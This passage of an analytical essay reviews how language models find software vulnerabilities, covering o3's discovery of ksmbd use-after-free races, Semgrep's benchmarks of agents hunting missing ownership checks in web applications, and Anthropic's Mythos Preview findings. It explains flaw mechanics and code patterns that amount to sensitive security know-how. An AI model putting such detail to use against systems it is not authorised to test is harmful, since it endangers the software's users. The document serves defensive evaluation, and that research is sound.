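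But while reading the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899, in the logoff handler. The smaller input covered session setup, so it could not have exposed this bug. Checking the handlers one at a time might also have missed it, because the server frees the object in one handler while another may still be using it.

Heelan mentions a report of the new flaw, so at least one run found it, but he doesn't say how many did. Simon Willison's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Heelan's post, gives the rate as 1 in 100, but that figure is for the Kerberos bug. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, compared with 8 to 28 on the smaller input, but doesn't specify which reports he counted for the 1 to 50 figure.

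### Logging off while another connection is busy

The new flaw requires two connections bound to one session. The table follows a single user's requests in order of time.

| Step | Connection A | Connection B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | The server starts a request that needs the session's user object |
| 2 | The client logs off | The request is still running |
| 3 | The server waits for A's other requests, but not for B's | The request is still running |
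| 4 | The server frees the user object and clears the pointer | The request is still running |
| 5 | | The request tries to use the object that the server has freed |

NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) gives one example of the overlap, in which connection A logs off while connection B is still asking to bind to the session. o3 also explained in its report why the server doesn't prevent this. The server counts the requests using a session so that it doesn't free the session too early, but it keeps no such count for the user object inside the session.

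The logoff handler waits for outstanding work on only one connection before freeing a user object that several connections share. Read alone, the handler looks careful, because it also marks the session as expired before freeing the object and clears the pointer afterward to prevent later use. Kalashnikov's *[PATCH 6.6] ksmbd*, which backports Heelan's patch to an older kernel, fixes the bug by deleting the four lines that free the object and clear the pointer.

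### A gap in Heelan's own fix

When Heelan found the Kerberos bug, he proposed a standard fix for a dangling pointer, which was to set `sess->user` to `NULL` immediately after freeing the object. Later code would then detect the null pointer and not use it.

o3's report on the logoff flaw showed him that it wasn't enough. The logoff handler already cleared the pointer and was vulnerable anyway, because another thread could use the object in the short interval between the two steps. The Kerberos code had the same interval. Heelan had even relied on session binding when he triggered an earlier ksmbd bug, but it had not occurred to him here.

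The remaining vulnerability received its own CVE number, and NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* describes it in much the same way, with another thread able to use the object before the server clears the pointer. Heelan also wrote the second fix, as his *[PATCH OLK-5.10] ksmbd* message shows.

Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some proposed the same inadequate fix he had, clearing the pointer, while others explained that this would not work because of session binding. The sample report he published, *o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*, recommends clearing the pointer and adds that it would be better to keep the old object until a new one exists. That also seems inadequate, since another connection could still be using the old object when the server eventually frees it.

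Given the same code, o3 explained the whole problem on some attempts and missed half of it on others. Heelan thought that in theory he would have produced a better fix with o3's help, but he doubted that in practice he would have read each report closely enough to notice the good ones among so many false ones.

### What repeated runs buy

If a model finds a bug with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is

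1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At o3's rate of 8%, the chance that 20 runs all miss is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 81%. The next table gives the same calculation for Heelan's other rates. The last column assumes 28 false reports per 100 runs, which was o3's rate on the smaller input.

| Runs | o3, smaller input (8%) | Sonnet 3.7, smaller input (3%) | o3, larger input (1%) | False reports from o3, smaller input |
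|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 81% | 46% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 36 | 95% | 67% | 30% | 10 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 63% | 28 |

A model that misses the bug in 92% of runs has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 36 runs, so it can be useful to someone willing to run it that many times. Sonnet 3.7, a weaker model, needs about 100 runs for the same chance. On the larger input, o3 would need about 300.

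Eight hits are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the chance of at least one hit in 20 runs is between 56% and 96%.

Independence is a fair assumption for repeated runs of one model on one prompt, but the formula fails if p is an average over different bugs. If a model hypothetically had a 16% chance per run of finding each bug in one half of a set, and no chance of finding the others, its average would be 8%, but 20 runs would find only about 48% of the bugs. Heelan's rate describes one bug, so it doesn't imply that 36 runs would find 95% of the bugs in ksmbd.

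Repeated runs also produce false reports. The handler in this experiment was known to contain a bug, but a real search would also cover handlers that contain none. If one handler in ten had a bug like this and o3 behaved the same way on all ten, 20 runs on each would yield about 1.6 correct reports and 56 false ones. A majority vote would not help, because o3 found no bug in most of its runs on the flawed handler.

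Heelan sorted the reports by reading them, drawing on weeks of familiarity with the code, or at least an auditor's knowledge of it, that few other users would have. In the Hacker News discussion, moyix suggested an easier way to check use-after-free bugs. KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to AddressSanitizer, reports the use of freed memory, so an agent can test its own theories against the unmodified server. Heelan made a similar point in the comments under his post, saying that with some means of verification, it hardly matters if 99% of the output is nonsense. He found it more useful to think of a model as a fuzzer, "sampling from a distribution", than as something that understands code.

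KASAN is less decisive for a race between two connections than for a simpler memory error, because it reports a fault only if the two threads happen to overlap at the right moment. A test that produces no report therefore proves little, but a report confirms that the program used freed memory. No comparable tool could sort the reports from 36 runs on the invoice route.

### Finding the Kerberos bug by its shape

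A few months after Heelan's post, a developer known as noperator reproduced the discovery of the Kerberos bug much more reliably in *slice*. noperator first ran the static analyser CodeQL on all 26,400 lines of the ksmbd directory. Its built-in use-after-free rules found nothing, so noperator wrote a looser query for any object that the code frees in one place and uses in another.

That produced 1,722 candidates. Keeping only pairs within three function calls of each other left 217. GPT-5 mini then checked whether each use could follow the free and involve the same object, which left about 9. GPT-5 examined those in detail. The procedure found the Kerberos bug in all 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35 each. In one run it also returned a second result, which noperator had not reviewed.

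noperator already knew about the bug and loosened the query until it caught it, so this was not a blind search. Both the models and the procedure had changed since Heelan's test, so the improvement from 8% to 100% can't be credited to either alone. Still, as one would expect of a pattern-rich class, a database query could select the right pair of lines from 26,400 using only the structure of the flaw, leaving the models a narrow question about each candidate.

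The logoff flaw would probably have been harder for this procedure to find. The procedure links a free to a use through a chain of function calls, but in the logoff flaw the two happen on separate threads connected only through shared data. A wider query could include such pairs, but it would also return many more candidates.

Later discoveries suggest that races of this kind follow a recognisable pattern too. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in ksmbd. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux*, when a client logged off on one connection, the server again waited only for that connection's requests before freeing an object that a second connection was using. This time the object held a shared folder's settings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, in July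 2026 an intern at the security firm STAR Labs, who had never worked on the Linux kernel before, used AI help to find a race in the kernel's network scheduler, where one function could free an entry while another was still reading it.

### Does the case show better reasoning?

People usually take the ksmbd discovery as a sign that better reasoning made models useful for finding real flaws. Heelan wrote that o3 was a leap forward in reasoning about code. The security company Irregular lists the case in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* as one result of a change in 2025, which it attributes to improved reasoning along with better tools and longer context windows.

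This view has considerable support. No single line of the logoff handler is wrong, so to explain the flaw, o3 had to combine the binding of connections to sessions, the limited scope of the wait, and the missing reference count on the user object. There was no published report for it to copy. Its explanation was also right in detail, unlike many of those behind correct verdicts in the tests on labelled functions. It exposed a mistake in an expert's patch, which matching the word "free" to a later use would not have done.

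Ryan, a commenter on Heelan's post, objected that language models do not reason at all, and that the new bug was unsurprisingly close to the one Heelan was testing for. The bugs are indeed close, since both free the same object, and the prompt asked for exactly this type of flaw. On the question of reasoning, Heelan replied that he would make the same claim about a fuzzer that solved the problem. A comparison of models depends on whether their output matches what the code does, and here it did, at least in the runs that succeeded.

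It is much less certain that training to reason caused the success. Heelan reported no results from other models on the larger input, so it is unknown whether Sonnet 3.7 would also have found the logoff flaw in 100 tries. The experiment also became famous because it worked, and it used only one of the several bugs he had found in ksmbd as a benchmark. He left o3's results on the others for a later post.

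### Hard to trace, easy to define

Even if o3 found the bug entirely through reasoning, it didn't have to work out what ksmbd should allow. No program should use memory after freeing it, so o3 only had to work out how ksmbd behaves.

This distinction may not be so clean. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *VulInstruct* that every vulnerability, however local, breaks some expectation about safe behaviour that developers rarely write down. Their examples include using freed memory and failing to reset a session after a login error. Their system extracts such expectations from past fixes and gives them to a model before it reads new code. The system judged 17.2% of PrimeVul's pairs correctly, about a third more than the best alternative they tested.

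Their method works, however, because the expectations carry over between projects. A rule learned from a messaging library that failed to check a server's name helped the system find the same omission in a web filter. The rule against using freed memory also carries over. The rule "only the owner may read an invoice" does not carry over, because it is false in the company that shares its invoices.

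A label such as use-after-free records which rule the program broke and reveals nothing about how hard it is to notice. Spain's cybersecurity institute, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), files the gap left by Heelan's first fix under CWE-416, the same number that a student would give to a ten-line exercise that frees a variable and reads it on the next line. A flaw in the Rust compiler, which later appeared in a test of historical logic bugs, is another memory error with a logical cause. Difficulty of tracing the code and difficulty of inferring the rule vary separately:

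| | Code easy to trace | Code hard to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies to every program | Freeing an object and reading it on the next line | The ksmbd logoff flaw |
| Rule belongs to one program | The invoice route | An ownership check that fails only when two requests overlap |

A study that compares use-after-free with IDOR by label alone could put the hardest cases of one against the easiest of the other.

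The ksmbd bugs are less related to authorization than their location suggests. They are in the code for logging in and logging off, and the object that the server frees describes a user, but a bug in authentication code isn't necessarily an authentication error. Heelan's experiment did not test whether the server let anyone reach a file they should not have.

The repaired logoff handler raises that question. Since the patch, logging off on connection A no longer frees the user object, so a request on connection B can finish without accessing freed memory. No memory checker can determine whether the server should let that request finish after the user has logged off, because that depends on what logging off means in the SMB protocol. To recognise a violation, a model would need the protocol's rules or would have to infer them.

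It would be much harder to write a briefing like the one Heelan gave o3 for such a flaw. He could describe ksmbd's architecture, threads and trusted components without revealing the bug, because any capable model has already learned that using freed memory is wrong. An equally helpful briefing on the invoice application would have to include who may read which invoice, and a model given those rules would only have to look for the missing condition.

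## 2025 to August 2026: looking for missing ownership checks in real web applications

Semgrep, which makes the static analyser of the same name, began testing models on missing ownership checks in 2025. It prompted them to look for IDORs, much as Heelan prompted o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, but did not tell them who was allowed to do what, so they had to work that out from each application's code. Semgrep has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a product that finds IDORs and competes with some of the tools in its comparisons.

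### Eleven applications and six kinds of flaw

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Codex, running the reasoning model o4-mini at high effort. The applications were actively maintained and had more than 800,000 lines of code in total. Semgrep avoided the usual practice applications, which are deliberately vulnerable and often have comments or file names that reveal the flaws.

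Semgrep ran both as unaided agents, once per application for each of six classes of flaw. It wrote the prompt as if from one of the application's developers, claiming that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the named class and asking the agent to find, explain and fix them all. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 of the agents' reports by hand and tested most of them, especially IDORs, on the running applications.

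The table shows how many of each agent's reports were correct. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Semgrep's label "auth bypass" could cover failures of authentication as well as authorization.

| Class | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
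| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Auth bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SSRF | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| All six | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Claude Code's IDOR reports were four times as likely to be right as its SQL injection reports. One would expect the opposite, because SQL injection is the standard example of a vulnerability with many recognizable patterns, while IDOR depends on what the application is meant to allow.

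Semgrep attributes this to the difficulty of following data through code. To confirm an SQL injection in a large application, the agent may have to track a value from a request through several functions and files, and notice any step that makes it harmless. Claude Code often lost track of the value or mistook fixed data for user input. For cross-site scripting, it also had to connect code on the server with code in the browser. A missing ownership check, however, may be visible in one short handler, especially if neighbouring handlers have the check.

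A missing check in one place can be easier for a model to find than a long data flow, even though the data flow is easier to define. Static analysers find long data flows more easily than missing checks.

### Precision without recall

Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, a term that usually means recall, but they are precision and don't measure how many flaws the agents missed. If the 11 applications contained 130 real IDORs and two SQL injections, Claude Code would have found 10% of the IDORs and both SQL injections. Semgrep acknowledges that it could not measure misses because nobody had a complete list of the flaws.

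Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Scanners have checked for SQL injection for decades, and modern web frameworks prevent most of it by default, so popular applications may have very little left. The prompt nevertheless stated that there were several SQL injection flaws, and Claude Code often responded by recommending a safer form for a query that was already safe. An agent equally good at finding SQL injection and IDORs would have higher measured precision on IDORs because more of them remain.

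The IDOR result also depends heavily on one application, which Semgrep labels PY-APP-002. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports for that application were correct. In the other ten applications, 3 of 49 reports were correct (6%), about the same as Claude Code's precision on SQL injection.

Unlike Claude Code, Codex did best on path traversal and SSRF, both of which involve user input reaching a dangerous operation. Across both agents, 24 of 159 reports of IDOR and auth bypass (15%) were correct, as were 43 of 286 reports (15%) in the other four classes. The study gives good reason not to assume that models must do worse on authorization, but it is weak evidence that they do better.

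### The same search three times

Semgrep repeated the IDOR search three times on three of the applications, and the findings differed each time. In PY-APP-002, the application where Claude Code did best, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. If the main experiment had produced three correct reports there instead of ten, Claude Code's overall IDOR precision would have been 12%.

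Semgrep attributes the variation between runs to the agent having to summarise what it reads in a large repository, which loses details such as function names. That probably contributes, but o3's answers also varied between runs in Heelan's experiment, where it received all the code at once and had nothing to summarise. Some of the variation would therefore probably remain even if the agent lost no details.

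The wording of the task also affected the results. Claude Code's built-in `/security-review` command checks proposed changes for security flaws of any kind. When Semgrep ran it on three entire applications, including PY-APP-002, it found one cross-site scripting flaw and no IDORs.

### Four places for an ownership check

Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (November 2025) examined the IDOR reports more closely and added a run of Codex with a newer model, GPT-5-Codex. The three configurations found 15 real, previously unknown flaws and made 93 false reports. The code flagged in the false reports usually did look vulnerable, but the agent had rarely checked beyond one function or file.

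The researchers sorted the reports into four levels by where the application enforced its access rules. The examples below are shortened from theirs or adapted to the invoice application.

At the simplest level, there is no check at all. One application had a function for checking access to a project, and the framework called it before every request, but the developers had not written it yet:

```python
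def check_project_access(project):
    pass  # TODO: write this for the next release

router = APIRouter(prefix="/{project}",
                   dependencies=[Depends(check_project_access)])
```

The only thing left to decide is whether the omission is intentional, and here the comment settles it.

At the next level, everything relevant to the decision is in one function or file. Claude Code found a flaw of this kind, now CVE-2025-59034, in Indico, a system for managing events. This is the core of it:

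```python
def export_user(self, user):        # user is the person asking
    user = User.get(self._user_id)  # user is now the person asked about
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        raise HTTPAPIError("Access denied", 403)
    return UserSchema().dump(user)
```

The second line overwrites the user making the request with the user whose record they requested. The check then tests whether that user may modify their own record, which is always true, so anyone can read anyone's account details. Claude Code had to identify which user the check applied to, but everything it needed was within a few lines.

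At the third level, the check is spread across files. The handler looks exactly like a vulnerable one:

```python
# routes.py
def show(number):
    return load_invoice(number)

# services.py
def load_invoice(number):
    invoice = db.get(Invoice, number)
    if not invoice.allows(current_user):
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice

# models.py
class Invoice(Base):
    def allows(self, user):
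        return self.owner_id == user.id
```

An agent that reads only `routes.py` will wrongly report an IDOR. It has to follow the call into a second file and the ownership rule into a third to see that the route is safe.

At the hardest level, the framework applies the check automatically, so there isn't even a call to follow:

```python
class Dashboard(AdminOnly):
    def get(self, project_id):
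        return self.project_data(project_id)

# in another file
class AdminOnly(Resource):
    method_decorators = [login_required, admin_required]
```

The `get` method contains no permission check. The check comes from `AdminOnly`, whose decorators run before every request. Other applications attach it to the route in a configuration file, so it appears in neither the handler nor its parent class.

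| Where the application enforces access | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) | Codex (GPT-5-Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 correct | No reports | 0 of 5 |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Across several files | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatically, through the framework | 0 of 18 | No reports | 0 of 4 |

(Claude Code's rows add up to 14 correct reports, although Semgrep's total is 13.)

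Claude Code's precision falls from 69% where there is no check to zero where the protection is outside the file. The newer GPT-5-Codex doesn't show the same decline, but it had only two correct findings, which is too few to establish a trend.

Some of Claude Code's decline follows from how the researchers defined the levels. If an application has no check, reporting it as missing is correct unless the developers left it out on purpose. If the framework enforces a check elsewhere, the same report is wrong unless that check is faulty. The table is therefore good evidence about what causes false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real flaws the agents missed at each level. Measuring that would require a set of applications with known faults in their distributed checks.

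Even perfect tracing would not have prevented another group of false alarms. Agents often found, correctly, that changing an identifier in a web address gave access to another record, but the records were public profiles or shared resources. In the notation used earlier, permitted(u, r) held for everyone, and the agents had assumed it held only for the owner.

### Measuring recall

By June 2026, Semgrep's researchers had identified the genuine IDORs in a collection of real repositories, so they could estimate recall. Semgrep had also replaced the short prompt with a guided one that explains what an IDOR is, describes common patterns and things to ignore, and recommends a way to investigate. The model still has to navigate the code on its own.

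Semgrep's own product, Semgrep Multimodal, adds a scaffold. Static analysis first lists the application's endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests), and the scaffold then gives them to the model one at a time. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that models judge an endpoint well once they look at it, but can overlook up to 90% of endpoints when they search on their own.

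With the guided prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 found 12.6% of the known flaws. It found 12.2% when run in Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, and 43.5% when run in Semgrep Multimodal. Precision was between 64% and 71% in all three. Claude Security cost $72.55 per correct finding, against $0.77 for the guided prompt, so a scaffold does not always help.

The result supports the view that choosing what the model reads is the main bottleneck, but Semgrep's account of its earlier tests suggests that better prompts could have provided much of the scaffold's original advantage. Multimodal had previously found seven or eight times as many flaws as the model alone. That fell to 3.5 times after the researchers improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the recall of the models Multimodal was compared with.

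Ten days later, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported F1 scores for more models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 39%. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 37% with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in what the author assumed was Codex, and 61% in Semgrep Multimodal.

GLM-5.2 effectively tied with Claude Code. Its lead, which attracted attention, was only two points in a single run. The two also used different software, with GLM-5.2 running in a minimal scaffold called Pydantic AI and the Claude models in Anthropic's. More surprisingly, Claude Code scored lower with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 than with Opus 4.6, whether their score was 28%, as in the results table, or 32%, as in the text.

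### Did the models understand what they found?

A model might score well by recognising familiar-looking code. Semgrep's July 2026 audit, *Grounded or Gamed?*, tests for this using what Semgrep calls groundedness. Semgrep scanned the repository on which models had done worst, which has 27 known IDORs, five times with each system.

For the counterfactual test, the researchers repaired each flaw a model had reported and scanned the code again. If the report depended on the missing check, it should disappear. For the metamorphic test, they renamed variables and functions without changing what the code did, and the report should remain. Selectivity measures whether a model avoids flagging safe code, such as a lookup that only administrators can reach, when it has the same structure as vulnerable code. Stability measures how consistently a model reports the same flaws across scans.

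| System | Counterfactual | Metamorphic | Selectivity | Stability | Recall per scan | Found in any of five scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 16% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.63 | 14% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.84 | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.6) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 21% | 22% |

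Semgrep concluded that none of the models was gaming the benchmark. The counterfactual result is encouraging because the models dropped every report once the researchers added an ownership condition, whereas GPT-4 had called both the flawed and the repaired function vulnerable in more than half of the PrimeVul pairs. If the models had only learned what an IDOR usually looks like, they might have kept reporting the repaired code.

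But the tests are easier to pass than "grounded" implies. A crude rule that reports any lookup without a visible ownership or administrator check would pass the counterfactual test. It would also pass the selectivity test on Semgrep's published example, where the first line of the safe handler names the administrator check. The renaming in the published example was also incomplete. Most names became meaningless labels such as `mv8`, but `get_file_by_id` was unchanged, and that name alone suggests an IDOR. None of the tests kept the code the same and changed who was allowed to see the data.

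All five models found the same 4 of the 27 IDORs, and each of 4 others was found by at least one model. No model found the remaining 19 in any scan. In about half of these, the relevant authorization was spread along a request's path through the application. The others were as simple as the flaws the models found. The models reported a missing ownership check when the handler returned a file, but overlooked the same omission when it returned a document, a prompt or a tool.

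Downloading someone else's file is the standard tutorial example, and Semgrep's researchers wrote that the models had "learned the canonical pattern, not general reasoning". That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models reason soundly. The models may instead have never opened the other handlers, since they skip so many endpoints. Semgrep Multimodal partly tests this by listing the endpoints for the model. It found only 2 of the 19, so directing the model to the right place was not enough to find most of them, at least with Opus 4.6.

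### An older and a newer model, each with and without the scaffold

Later in July, Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) reported results for several models both with the guided prompt and in Semgrep Multimodal. For IDORs, this comes close to the design needed to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

| Model | Guided prompt: precision | Guided prompt: recall | Multimodal: precision | Multimodal: recall |
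|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 14% | 73% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 25% | 53% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 21% | 73% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 68% | 23% | 60% | 30% |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall by 11 percentage points with the prompt alone and by 37 points in the scaffold. The scaffold added 48 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 11 for Opus 4.8. So the effects of the model and the scaffold depend on each other. GPT-5.6 Sol seems able to recognise many more flaws than it reaches on its own, while Kimi K3 gains little from having the endpoints chosen for it.

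The scaffold raised recall but also produced many more false alarms. For every 100 real flaws in the code, GPT-5.6 Sol with the prompt would report about 25, along with 3 or 4 false alarms. In the scaffold, it would report 73, along with about 65 false alarms.

Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026), which describes ten runs, has as its headline result that the new models more than doubled recall but had lower precision. The figures for Semgrep Multimodal fit that result, but with the prompt alone, GPT-5.6 Sol had less than double GPT-5.5's recall and slightly higher precision.

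Repository size may also matter. On the largest test repository, Kimi K3 averaged an F1 of about 6%, and even GLM and the leading closed models averaged only about 20%. Kimi K3's score stayed low when Semgrep reran the test several times, but one repository isn't enough to establish that size was the cause.

### The August comparison

In late August, Semgrep compared its product with two from AI companies: Claude Security, running Anthropic's Mythos model, and OpenAI's Codex Security. The benchmark had 275 labels across four repositories. Of these, 144 marked real IDORs, and the rest marked safe code that a tool might wrongly report. These are the results in Semgrep (2026):

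| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 57.5% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | 80.1% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Codex Security | Not given | 11.3% | 17.7% |

Codex Security's recall and F1 imply a precision of roughly 41%. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, and most of its reports were correct. Semgrep Multimodal found more than four times as many flaws, but over 40% of its reports were wrong.

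Across three runs, Semgrep Multimodal reported 63 real IDORs that Mythos missed, 40 of them in every run. Many were in code that did check authorization, but for the wrong object. In the invoice application, a route for deleting comments might look like this:

```python
require_access(user, invoice_id)
comment = db.get(Comment, comment_id)
db.delete(comment)
```

A user can submit the number of their own invoice with the number of a comment on someone else's invoice. The program checks that the user can access the first invoice, then deletes the comment without checking that it belongs to that invoice. Looking up the comment by both numbers would fix this. To find such a flaw, a tool has to determine whether the object the program checked is the one it changes. Semgrep argues that static analysis should follow identifiers through the code and the model should decide whether the check covers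 the right object.

The comparison overstates how much of the difference comes from better analysis. Claude Security searches for many kinds of vulnerability, while this benchmark counts only IDORs, and Claude Code's general security command had already missed IDORs that a specific prompt found. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that a language model judged whether Mythos's reports matched the labels, while fixed rules scored the other models in that post. Mythos was available only inside Claude Security, so the model's effect on its score can't be separated from the product's. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds.

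### Semgrep's interest in the result

Semgrep opened a private beta of its IDOR-finding product on November 12, 2025 (*Join the Private Beta for AI-Powered Detection*), nine days after publishing its study of where Claude Code and Codex went wrong. In a post promoting the product, Semgrep cited o3's low success rate on Heelan's Kerberos bug as evidence that models alone are unreliable.

Semgrep has been fairly open about its commercial interest in the results. On August 25, it kept its own product out of the main tables, explaining that a vendor's benchmark with the vendor's product on top was "worth exactly what you'd expect". Two days later, it published the comparison in which its product ranked first. It has also published unfavourable results, including the 17 IDORs that its scaffold and every model missed.

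Semgrep's results could also be biased in subtler ways than selective reporting. Semgrep began benchmarking to find where its scaffold performed poorly. If its engineers then improved the scaffold using these repositories, the product was tuned on the test data. And if Semgrep's own tools helped find the flaws that the researchers labelled, the labelled set would under-represent the kinds of flaws those tools miss, which would raise the product's measured recall.

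Benchmark results can depend heavily on who runs the test. In *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, Hasan, whose company competes with Semgrep, reports that his company's scanner came first with 95% recall and Semgrep came near the bottom with 19%. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent, scored 52%. The benchmark covers many kinds of flaw, so it doesn't contradict Semgrep's figures, but each company chose a test on which its own product came first. Duarte and colleagues' *ABSENTIA* reports an independent test of a scaffold on authorization flaws.

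### Which scores can be compared over time

The 22% from 2025 and the 59.9% from August 2026 are not comparable, because the first is Claude Code's precision and the second is Semgrep Multimodal's recall. Precision rose from 22% or less in 2025 to about 70–90% for most models with the guided prompt in 2026. That suggests fewer false alarms, but the improvement is only partly due to newer models, because the guided prompt lists things to ignore and the set of repositories also changed.

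Even in 2026, results for the same model varied from post to post. The August 14 figures come from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026). All figures below are for models run without Semgrep's scaffold.

| Model and measure | June | July 22 | August 14 | August 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, recall | 12.6% | 21.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, precision | 71.4% | 91.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
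| GLM-5.2, F1 | 39% | 34.5% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, recall | | | 58.8% | 38.2% |

GLM-5.2 did not get worse over the summer, so its 12-point drop must come from chance or from changes in the test or scoring. A difference of that size between two posts is therefore not evidence that one model is better than another.

The revision to Opus 5's results matters most. On August 14, its recall was 58.8% and its precision 74.1% with only the guided prompt. Two weeks later, Semgrep Multimodal's results were 59.9% and 57.5%, so by the earlier figures, a model without the scaffold had about the same recall as the product and fewer false alarms. On August 25, Semgrep lowered Opus 5's recall to 38.2%. It didn't explain the revision, but it did say that its rule for matching reports to labels had affected results enough to require new runs.

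Recall figures within the August 25 post may not be fully comparable either. Mythos's recall of 13.9% is 20 of 144 flaws. GLM-5.2's recall is higher, at 16.0%, but its cost of $4.29 per run and $0.23 per correct finding implies about 19 correct findings, which is 16.0% of 119 flaws rather than 144. If Semgrep did use a smaller total for GLM-5.2, it ranked GLM-5.2 above Mythos on recall even though GLM-5.2 found about one fewer flaw.

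The safest comparisons are between models that Semgrep tested together, with the same prompt and scoring, and whose results differ by a large margin. By that standard, Opus 5 is a real advance on Opus 4.8, since even Opus 5's lower figure is more than twice Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.6 Sol is also better than GPT-5.5 in the July results. Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than Opus 4.7 in August (14.3% against 23.5%), so progress wasn't steady, but the best models without a scaffold improved at finding IDORs during 2026.

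Semgrep did not repeat its six-class comparison with the newer models, so there is no matching trend for injection. The July audit did test one other class, SSRF, a pattern-rich class in which finding a flaw usually involves following an address from a request to the code that contacts it. Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 found 5.6% of the known SSRF flaws in the repository where it had found 22% of the known IDORs over five scans. This is thin evidence because it covers one model and one repository, but it measures recall, and the difference is in the same direction as in Claude Code's 2025 results.

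## April to October 2026: logic and authentication flaws found in deployed software

Semgrep's researchers could estimate recall because they already knew of many flaws in the repositories they tested. During 2026, Anthropic, GitHub and others also reported previously unknown flaws in deployed software. No reports of these flaws existed for the models to memorise, so the finds are good evidence that models can discover logic and authentication flaws, but much weaker evidence about how often models miss them.

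### What Anthropic reported in April

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines logic bugs as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. This definition is a little broader than one limited to violations of a single program's own rules, because a specification can be a public standard that hundreds of programs follow.

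The researchers reported logic bugs in cryptography libraries that let attackers forge certificates or decrypt communications. In web applications, the model found ways to log in without a password or two-factor code, and ways for visitors who had not logged in to make themselves administrators. It also found a logic bug in Linux that involved no memory error. The kernel randomises the addresses of its code in memory so that attackers can't predict them, but one part of the kernel was written to give ordinary programs one of those addresses.

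Anthropic could disclose few details because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, including all the web logic flaws it had reported to maintainers. For some findings it published a hash of the report, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but will later prove the report existed in April. One logic flaw, apparently in the cryptography library Botan, had become public that day. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains that Botan trusted any certificate whose name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, without checking that the two certificates were the same.

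According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does. For example, they say the model recognizes that a login function should admit only authorized users. This rule is fairly easy to infer because login functions have the same purpose in nearly every application and the function's name indicates it. Whether a colleague may read a particular invoice is harder to infer. The assessment gives no detection rate for violations of either kind of rule.

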